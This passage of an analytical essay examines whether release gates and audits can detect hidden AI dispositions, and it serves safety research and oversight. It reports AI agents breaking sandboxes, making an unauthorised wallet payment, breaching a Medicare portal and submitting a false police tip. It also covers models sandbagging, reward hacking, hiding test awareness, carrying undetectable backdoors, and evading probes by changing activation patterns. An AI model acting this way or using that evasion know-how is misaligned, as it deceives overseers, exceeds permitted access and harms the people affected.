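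The quality of the test is the correlation, ρ, between the two numbers. In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This comes to a quarter if the score is unrelated to true value (ρ = 0). After selection, the share was 35%. It fell steadily as the correlation rose and reached zero when the test measured true value perfectly. Raising the pass mark on the same test made little difference, with the final share staying between 19% and 21%, so a gatekeeper in this simulation gains much more from a better test.

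This simulation effectively models neutral hitchhiking. Selection favours beliefs with high scores, and the harm that deceptive beliefs do comes along without affecting their spread. Despite the name, these beliefs involve no intention to deceive.

In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters: one mostly beneficial, one roughly neutral, and one that tested well but did harm. When the harmful cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs at the start, 32% of the beliefs at the end tested well and did harm. The 32% also includes harmful beliefs from the other two clusters, so these figures don't show that deception tripled.

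Eicher then tested three remedies, each alone and all together. Improving the evaluators' ability to detect harmful beliefs reduced the deceptive share but also lowered test scores. Rewriting the tests to target common deceptive beliefs reduced the models' true value. The third remedy randomly replaced some inherited beliefs with new ones. Only the combination of all three reduced deception and raised true value without lowering scores. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so two of them might have been enough.

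Neither Harris nor Eicher measures real AI systems. Harris proves what follows from his assumptions, and Eicher's numbers depend on how the invented beliefs are distributed. Their work helps identify what matters, above all whether deception raises or lowers a model's chances, but only evidence from real development can settle that question.

### Whether deception pays

Boudry thinks selection in AI development works against deception. He argues that deception would evolve only if deceptive AIs outcompeted honest ones over many generations, in the environment where selection actually takes place. He sees the reverse, because laboratories respond to apparent deception by retraining the model and selecting against the behaviour in later releases. He quotes Will Rinehart's argument that AI companies are racing towards better alignment, with newer models scoring better on alignment tests.

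*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and sycophantic rather than selfish or domineering. That may be right about domination, but a wish to please doesn't prevent deception. The paper itself reports that chatbots have encouraged users in delusions and even suicide by going along with them. If the person judging a model rates agreeable falsehoods above unwelcome truths, the model can mislead that person without wanting to dominate them.

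The main reply to Boudry is that retraining penalises only deception that someone detects. Better results on alignment tests could mean that models are more honest, or only that they are harder to catch. Training against bad behaviour may even contribute to the problem. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may keep its underlying motive and learn only which behaviour earns reward in which situation. They cite preliminary evidence from an earlier experiment, in which training against scheming carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

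Boudry accepts similar reasoning about AIs that have gone feral. He quotes a warning from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that any control that isn't completely successful will select for the ability to evade it, much as antibiotics promote resistance. But this pressure comes from the gaps in the control, so it can also arise when humans decide which models reproduce. It also doesn't need many generations of released models, since the change in o3 happened within a single training run.

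Still, the reply shows only that discreet deception does better than clumsy deception. To do better than honesty, deception must also bring some advantage of its own, such as higher scores on tasks that a model can cheat on.

Suppose that 90 of 100 candidate models are honest, eight cheat clumsily and two cheat carefully. Honest models pass the gate half the time. Cheating raises scores, so cheats would pass 60% of the time if nobody checked for it. A check catches 80% of the clumsy cheats and 5% of the careful ones, so clumsy cheats pass 12% of the time and careful ones 57%. If each new round of models resembles the ones that passed, the share of cheats drops from 10% to about 3% after two rounds, when most of the clumsy cheats are gone. But careful cheats pass more often than honest models, so cheats make up 8% of the pool after ten rounds and 23% after twenty.

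Boudry's account would fit the first few rounds, when developers would catch cheats, remove them and end up with a more honest set of models. If cheating brought no advantage, his account would continue to fit, because the careful cheats would slowly decline too. With the advantage in the example, the careful cheats would spread unless the check caught more than a sixth of them. Developers can count the cheats they catch, but that number would fall whether the remaining models were honest or were careful cheats.

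## How large the unobserved margin is

A gate's unobserved margin is the share of consequential dispositions that it cannot detect. How much undetected cheating and other hidden dispositions matter depends partly on the size of this margin. If it is tiny, gatekeepers could have little to worry about in practice, even if they lack control over hidden dispositions in principle.

### Why there is no single figure

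Calculating the margin would require a complete list of a model's consequential dispositions, including undetected ones. Researchers can plant a disposition in a model and see whether auditors find it, but success with planted dispositions may not carry over to ones that arise by accident.

Even with a complete list of a model's dispositions, it would be unclear how to count them. A model that hides bad news from boards, customers and patients could have one disposition or three. Some dispositions also matter far more than others. If a model has ten bad ones, and the gatekeeper catches nine minor ones but misses one that could empty a bank's accounts, the unobserved margin is 10% by number but nearly 100% by potential damage.

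The choice of test also matters, as the results for Claude Mythos 5 show. The model overstepped the limits of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise in 21% of runs, according to Anthropic. In a test with a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs), it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic also simulated the kind of faulty exercise that had led to its own hacking incidents, and the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

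The tests measured different things, so these rates don't contradict each other. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But its pre-release audit gave no warning of misconduct this severe, so a gatekeeper who relied on that audit would have had none of these figures.

It is easier to ask how often one behaviour could occur in one kind of use, given what testers have seen so far.

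### What a clean test rules out

Suppose testers run a model n times, each run is independent of the others, and the model never misbehaves. If it misbehaves at a true rate of p, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high p could be before a clean record became too unlikely, with 5% as the cut-off:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

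p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1% after 3,000 clean runs, which would mean 10,000 failures in 10 million comparable uses.

| Clean runs | Highest rate still possible (95% bound) | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The bound is only an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero, but testers can't establish that by sampling. To rule out a failure rate above one in 10 million uses, they would need 30 million runs without a failure, three times the number of uses they were trying to protect.

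The runs also have to be independent, and often they aren't. If testers try 30 scenarios a hundred times each, they have 3,000 runs but a sample of only 30 scenarios. They learn a lot about how the model behaves in those 30, but if all 30 are clean, about one in ten of the scenarios that might come up could still provoke the behaviour.

The rule also assumes that the grader or monitor recognises every failure. If it recognises only a share s of them, the bound rises to 3 / (n × s), so a monitor that misses half the failures doubles the bound. For some misconduct, s may be close to zero. Anthropic tested new monitors on records of its hacking incidents. These monitors read a model's written reasoning to catch sabotage and recklessness. They missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because they relied on its written claims about being in a simulation and so registered no real harm. They caught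 the other incidents, and separate monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

The bound fails most badly when tests don't resemble use. Suppose 1% of real use consists of situations that the tests never include. The tests set no limit on what happens there, so in the worst case the model fails every time. After 3,000 clean runs, the highest possible overall rate is then

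0.99 × 0.1% + 1% ≈ 1.1%

That is about 110,000 failures in 10 million uses, eleven times the original figure. More runs of the same tests would reduce the 0.1% but not the 1%.

A model could plausibly have a very high failure rate in a situation that has not been tested. Anthropic says it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. It later built a test to fill this gap, and Mythos 5 failed about 80% of the time. Anthropic expects its tests to have other gaps.

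### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The rule of three considers only whether each run went wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a test with no failures by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to that prompt shows the behaviour. A model may refuse a dangerous request a hundred times in a row and still have one chance in 10,000 of complying. Researchers can estimate this chance by sampling many responses. They can also calculate the chance of one specific harmful answer, with less computation, from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

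Much of the risk often comes from a few prompts that are unusually good at eliciting the behaviour. Each prompt has some probability of eliciting it, and Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Q(n) rises with n because a larger pool contains more extreme prompts. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, suggests that −log Q(n) shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extend it to much larger numbers of prompts.

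In an invented example, the worst prompt in a hundred elicits the behaviour once in a million tries, and the worst in a thousand does so once in 10,000 tries. If Q is the worst prompt's probability of eliciting the behaviour, −log₁₀ Q falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by two thirds.

| Size of the pool | −log Q | Chance that the worst prompt elicits the behaviour | How it is known |
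|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 prompts | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 prompts | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 prompts | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who sent each of the thousand prompts once would almost certainly see no failure. But the forecast is that, among 100,000 prompts, one will probably produce a failure about once in every 60 tries.

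Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. These forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

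The team also tested dispositions closer to the ones at issue here, using multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere. They put these questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet under 100,000 sets of standing instructions that gave it different jobs and personalities. On average, their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by five percentage points. The error rose to 14 points when none of the tested instructions had made the bad answer more likely than not, and these are the cases gatekeepers most need to forecast.

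The experiments used models from 2024, and multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does when it acts freely. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many uses as the test, whereas developers would need to forecast for billions. More importantly, the method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and someone has to specify the behaviour before measuring its probability. It therefore helps with known faults that have rare triggers, but not with faults that nobody has thought of.

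Later work at OpenAI addresses both gaps. The company's deployment simulations start from real conversations, which brings test prompts closer to the ones users will send. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to infer from users' responses when a model has done something wrong, and then to diagnose the fault. This method can find faults that nobody named in advance, but it depends on users reacting to them, so it misses omissions that users never discover.

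### What surfaced late

Several incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 had gone unnoticed for weeks or months. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 cases of misbehaving agents on OpenAI's disclosure page by 16 October. The earliest dated from January, and most came from May or June but went undiscovered or undisclosed until months later. The four newest entries described events in June, three of which OpenAI did not learn about until August or September.

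In one of the four cases, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet online and made an unauthorised payment from it to complete a task. In another, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The automated grader for that task marked some responses correct and others incorrect, so training may sometimes have rewarded the intrusion.

Government documents give an unusually exact timeline of a breach at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and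 evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the incident.

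OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency. Only the first delay reflects the company's failure to observe the breach, but the second would also leave a regulator uninformed. An Australian official deciding in late August whether to approve an OpenAI model would not have known about the breach.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact and were much less serious than the earlier hacking incidents.

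Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved homicide and wrote in a Philadelphia police form that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

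The tip was flagged as spam, and the police did not pass it on to investigators. Anthropic found it in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

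These lists show only the minimum amount of misconduct, because they contain only what companies searched for, found and considered worth reporting. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, OpenAI's disclosure framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. A model that flattered its users or left bad news out of reports might never appear on such a list, even if it misled many people.

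Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later making a second catch. They multiply the sizes of the two catches and divide by the number of marked fish in the second. The same method can estimate the total number of incidents from two searches. Anthropic's first search of its hacking exercises found three serious incidents, and a much wider search found those three and one more. The estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that few incidents of that kind remain undiscovered.

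The method requires the two searches to find incidents independently, though, and both looked for transcripts with internet access and relied on AI to examine them. In the wider search, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. Both searches could easily have missed the same incident for the same reason. Four incidents are also too few for a dependable estimate.

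### Reasons to expect a small margin

The companies' records also contain encouraging figures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's findings, reports that the company's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, found that fewer than 0.01% of outputs circumvented a restriction and fewer than 0.0002% were clearly dishonest. These figures depend on what the monitors can detect, but even if they missed nine out of ten cases, the true rates would be low.

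Visible traits can also be a guide to hidden ones. Breeders have long used this kind of indirect selection, choosing animals by a trait they can measure in order to improve one they can't. If the two traits have a correlation of r, and the relationship between them is a straight line, then

expected gain in the hidden trait = r × gain in the visible trait

with both gains in standard deviations. Suppose good conduct in tests and good conduct in unseen situations have a correlation of 0.5. A developer who picks models two standard deviations above average in tests will then get models that are, on average, one standard deviation better than usual where nobody is looking. Since good and bad traits both tend to come in clusters, a positive correlation is plausible.

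Anthropic's investigation of its hacking incidents offers some evidence that tests can identify models that misbehave elsewhere. Mythos 5, which behaved worst in the incidents, also did unusually badly on separate tests of recklessness and of biased reasoning, the habit of interpreting evidence to justify continuing the task. More alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test that Anthropic had kept out of training, which suggests that better behavior can extend beyond the situations developers train on.

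But the correlation may weaken once developers train models to pass the visible test. Training can then raise the score without producing the trait that the score used to indicate, as happened when researchers diluted insecure code with good conversations. Even a perfect score may cover little. Earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail in some test scenarios, but every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on that evaluation, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. Yet Haiku 4.5 invented a witness account for the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's follow-up to the blackmail tests describes other failures, in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person to act for them.

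Developers can reduce misconduct quickly once they measure it. Mythos 5 used outside resources in 39% of scenarios in a weakened sandbox. Help Net Security reports that the rate in the same sandbox was 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, but the model often suspects it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

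Mythos Preview failed one of Anthropic's tests of reckless behaviour 0.8% of the time, down from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Yet the later Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model that Anthropic and the UK institute had tested. A large drop in failures on one test is good evidence about the behaviour it measures, but weaker evidence about related behaviours.

Progress also varies between developers. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes data on how often agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios.

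| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The lowest rate suggests that frequent cheating is avoidable. The highest rates show that models can reach the public with a fault that an outside company can measure, so some bad dispositions spread for reasons other than being hard to detect. A low rate in these scenarios doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but took a shortcut in 34% of runs in the small experiment that tempted it to cheat without mentioning a benchmark.

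### Whether a hidden disposition can do harm

A sceptic might doubt that the margin matters, because a disposition that never has a visible effect seems harmless, and somebody will notice and remove one that does. Boudry relies on something like the second point when he says that laboratories select against deceptive behaviour when it appears.

The sceptic is right about dispositions that never have any effect. If a model would reveal a secret to anyone who typed a certain forty-digit number, and nobody ever types it, no harm is done. But a disposition that doesn't affect what gatekeepers see before release can still do harm afterwards. How much harm it does depends on how soon someone notices, whether they can repair the damage, and whether they trace it to the right cause.

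Even a rare fault can do a lot of damage before anyone notices it. A model that is used a million times a day and fails once in 100,000 uses would fail ten times a day. If the developer took 54 days to notice, as OpenAI may have done with the Medicare breach, the model would have failed 540 times. The developer may have started building new models from the faulty one by then. Anthropic discovered only in August that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January. By then, Anthropic had also trained Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which both had their own hacking incidents. Nobody has shown that either model inherited anything relevant from the early version, which had gone through a significantly different mix of training environments. These delays may shrink, since OpenAI now monitors all its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs for misalignment.

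Retraining a model doesn't restore records it has deleted or make leaked credentials secret again. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. It then used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. If a single failure could be catastrophic, a safeguard that depends on seeing the first one comes too late.

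Harm can also be too thinly spread for anyone to notice. If an old model omits an important warning from 2.0% of its summaries and its successor omits one from 2.1%, no customer could detect the difference. Testers who wanted an 80% chance of detecting it, at the usual 5% significance level, would have to check about 315,000 summaries from each model. But in 10 million summaries, the successor would omit 10,000 more warnings.

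Finally, people may notice the harm but misidentify its cause. A detective who read the Philadelphia tip would have had little reason to suspect an AI model, because people send the police false tips too. Even Anthropic, which had complete transcripts, revised its explanation of its hacking incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. After further study it concluded that Claude had been reckless and biased towards the convenient conclusion, although it could not find a single root cause for the bias. If the company had stopped at its first explanation, it could have corrected the faulty internet settings and left the disposition in place.

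## Whether reading a model's internals would restore control

Developers can record every number their models calculate. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Interpretability researchers try to work out from the activations and the weights what the model is computing. A disposition that never affects a test result might still leave traces in them, like the uric acid in the Dalmatians' urine.

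Gatekeepers who found a bad disposition would still have to reject or repair the model, even if they otherwise liked it. When animal breeders gained genetic tests for hidden defects, they did not always stop breeding from carriers they otherwise liked.

### How the main methods work

A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to recognise one known property. To build a probe for lying, they collect answers they know to be honest or dishonest, record the activations a₁, a₂ and so on for each answer, and look for weights k₁, k₂ and so on that separate the two groups. Every new answer then gets a score:

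score = k₁ × a₁ + k₂ × a₂ + … + constant

If the score is above a threshold, the probe flags the answer. This takes so little computation that a developer can run probes on everything a model does. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking in real time, using a signal that accompanies it in the activations. (Goodfire sells interpretability tools.)

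Somebody has to decide what a probe should detect and find suitable examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also points out that probes detect correlations rather than causes. If all the lies in the training examples were short, the probe might detect short answers instead of lies. The same problem arises with Sober's toy, where the confusion is over colour rather than length.

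Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as legal language:

activations ≈ f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations that represents one feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. There may be many thousands of features, but training keeps almost all f values at zero for any one word. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. They can look for a fault without naming it in advance, but they have to spot the relevant feature among all the others.

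More recently, researchers have begun to translate activations into ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the original activation.

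This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, but they became more informative as training went on in all three Claude models that the team studied. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that the method improved at all their auditing tasks early in training, but that extended training can make it worse at some of them. The tasks included detecting whether a hint had misled a model and catching a fabrication it had not admitted. They also developed ways to reduce the false claims in such descriptions. In Sober's terms, training selects for descriptions that help rebuild activations, so it favors true descriptions only as long as truth helps with that.

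Finally, researchers can compare a model with its predecessor. Minder and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent compare activations from before and after fine-tuning. The agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. The comparison narrows the search to what changed, so it would miss a disposition that both models have. The argument about gatekeepers is largely about dispositions that pass from one model to the next.

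| Method | What researchers get | Do they have to say what to look for? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for one property | Yes, and they need examples of it |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features | No, but they have to recognise the relevant feature |
| Translation into text | A description in sentences, possibly with errors | No, but they have to choose which activations to translate |
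| Comparison with a predecessor | Differences between two models | No, but they see only what changed |

Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that testers see only behaviour, so it does not rule out these methods, all of which could reveal things that behaviour does not. They should help most when a model suspects a test and doesn't mention it, because the suspicion is part of what the model is computing at that moment. They help less with a fault that stays inactive until a rare cue appears. If no tester supplies the cue, the activations may contain no sign of the fault. It is still in the weights, but finding it there without knowing the cue is much harder.

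### Audits with a planted answer

Researchers test whether auditors can discover a hidden disposition by planting one in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue high scores from the programs that graded its answers, including by exploiting those programs' known errors, and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams that investigated the model had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

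The successful teams had the training data as well as access to the model's internals, and some of their best clues came from searching that data. Their success is therefore weaker support for access to internals than it looks. A regulator who received the weights without the data would have been worse off than those teams.

In a later game at the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model conceals how capable it is. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the models harmless oddities as decoys. The other team had 160 hours of work to identify the sandbaggers by questioning the models, reading transcripts and probing activations. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that were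 not sandbagging.

The probes did better than the transcripts, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger across many tasks. But they also flagged the decoys, and the auditors struggled to judge how far to trust the scores. In a further 80 hours, when the auditors could also train the models, they got two out of five right, still below the average of 2.5 expected from guessing at random.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor instead of human teams in *AuditBench*, so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or claiming to have solved impossible programming problems with rigged solutions. They trained the models not to admit these behaviours. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses, and an audit counted as a success if any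 was right.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote varied texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that got the audited model to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplied the first words of the audited model's answers | 51.6% |
| Altered activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

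None of the three best tools examines the model's internals. They put the model in unusual situations, where it may reveal something about its training. One model praised the work of researchers from Anthropic but treated everybody else normally. When the auditor had it write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor investigated that clue.

Tools that used activations raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. With models that had received the stronger training, the same tools made the auditor slightly less successful than conversation alone did. Altering activations to encourage honesty reduced success the most, because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't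 have and the auditor wasted time on these.

Sparse autoencoders helped an auditor with one model but not with another. The first model was sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The auditor noticed this in one of 16 attempts with conversation alone, and in eight with a list of active features, several of which concerned regulation and criticism of government. The second model rigged its programming solutions, and its active features included one for the format of competitive programming problems. The auditor saw this feature but still asked only general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues found more cases in which the auditor ignored or misread good evidence from a tool, much as OpenAI had misread the signs of flattery in GPT-4o.

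A more capable auditor might have made better use of the clues, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model even for its time. Translating a model's internals into text may also help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI auditors with this tool beat other auditors at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

### Planted and unplanned dispositions

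Nobody knows whether dispositions that arise by accident are easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted ones are easier to find. They added each behaviour in a short round of fine-tuning on a single subject, which changes a small and fairly readable part of what the model computes. A disposition that developed gradually over months of varied training might be spread much more thinly across the model's computation.

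Taylor and colleagues give a reason to think sandbagging could be easier to detect in a model that developed it by itself. In their study, people trying to defeat the auditors trained models to underperform without reasoning about it. A model that arrived at sandbagging by itself might have to reason about when to do it, and auditors could read that reasoning.

Planted dispositions also give auditors an advantage unrelated to how the model stores them. Sheshadri's auditor knew that each model had exactly one planted behaviour, and it had ten guesses. An auditor of a new commercial model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so it has no obvious point at which to stop looking. Even a good record of finding planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence about the size of a real release gate's unobserved margin.

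### What developers use these methods for now

Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how those parts work together. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. The team has found a complete explanation difficult but translating activations into text feasible, and tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

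Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explained that the team was giving up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on problems where it could measure progress. The UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

Lindsey also explains that the matter has become urgent because much of today's monitoring relies on models' written reasoning, and newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, gatekeepers will need better readings of activations just to keep seeing as much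 as they do now.

The clearest practical use so far is detecting when a model believes it is being tested but doesn't say so. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the company's auditors translated some of the model's activations into text and found such cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used independent methods to check their main findings from this audit.

Simple methods are sometimes enough. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked fully aligned in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. Researchers suppressed that recognition using the difference between two sets of activations, which worked better than more elaborate techniques. Reading the model's internals made the behavioural test more informative but did not replace it.

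### Backdoors that nobody can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) shows how a dishonest developer could give a model a backdoor, meaning a secret way to make it misbehave, and proves that no feasible test would reveal it.

Their simpler construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a string of characters that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Suppose h is an honest model that approves or rejects loan applications. The dishonest developer supplies a different model, h′:

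- if part of application x is a valid signature for the rest, h′(x) is the opposite of h(x)
- otherwise, h′(x) = h(x)

A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two models disagree. If forgery is infeasible, finding the backdoor by testing is also infeasible, however many applications the tester tries. Inspection would still expose this version of the backdoor, because anyone who examined the network could find the part that checks signatures.

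Inspection can also fail to detect a second construction. In some simple kinds of network, the developer draws certain weights at random and never changes them. A dishonest developer draws them from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that distinguishing the two distributions would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. Even an auditor with all the weights and training data could be unable to tell which distribution the developer used.

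The proof for this version covers particular simple networks, so it does not show that someone could hide a backdoor in a large language model equally well. It also assumes that someone hides a behaviour on purpose and keeps a key. An accidental disposition has no key, and there is no reason to expect ordinary training to arrange the weights so that finding a fault requires breaking a code. Such a disposition could still be hard to find without being disguised, as the Dalmatians' mutation was.

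The result means that no method can certify every possible model as free of hidden behaviour, so a regulator who distrusts a developer can't rule it out by examining the finished weights. Firms that build on somebody else's model have the same problem, because they may inherit a backdoor with the weights.

### Training on the readings

Readings that work well today could lose their value if developers use them to select or train models. A probe for deception flags models whose activations match a certain pattern. A model can avoid the flag by being honest or by being deceptive in a way that produces a different pattern, and a developer who only wants the flag to disappear will accept either. The earlier experiments on monitors that penalise cheating showed the same danger with behaviour.

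How much a probe helps depends on what developers do with the models it flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate models are deceptive, and a probe flags 90 of those and none of the honest ones. If the developer discards the flagged models, 910 remain, of which ten (about 1.1%) are deceptive. Now suppose the developer instead retrains the flagged models until the probe no longer flags them, and this removes the deception in 60 but only changes the pattern the probe detects in the other 30. All 1,000 models now pass, and 40 of them (4%) are deceptive. That is still lower than the original 10%, but the probe can no longer identify the deceptive models that remain.

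The usual reply is that the developer could train against one probe and reserve another, built from different examples, to check the result. If the reserved probe caught 90% of the remaining 40, only four would be left. It might catch far fewer, since two probes for the same property are likely to miss some of the same cases. And if the developer changes the training and tries again every time the reserved probe raises an alarm, this process will select models that happen to pass both probes. That selection effect is much weaker than the effect of training directly on the probe's score, but it grows with the number of attempts.

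Researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI are more hopeful. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* reports early signs that lie detectors based on activations hold up under adversarial pressure. This may be partly because a model needs some of its internal representations to do its work. If a model has to track what is true in order to lie well, it can't easily scramble that information without becoming a worse liar. It will take experiments to find out whether this protection survives long training against the detector, and the FAR.AI researchers say the area needs much more research.

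### One layer among several

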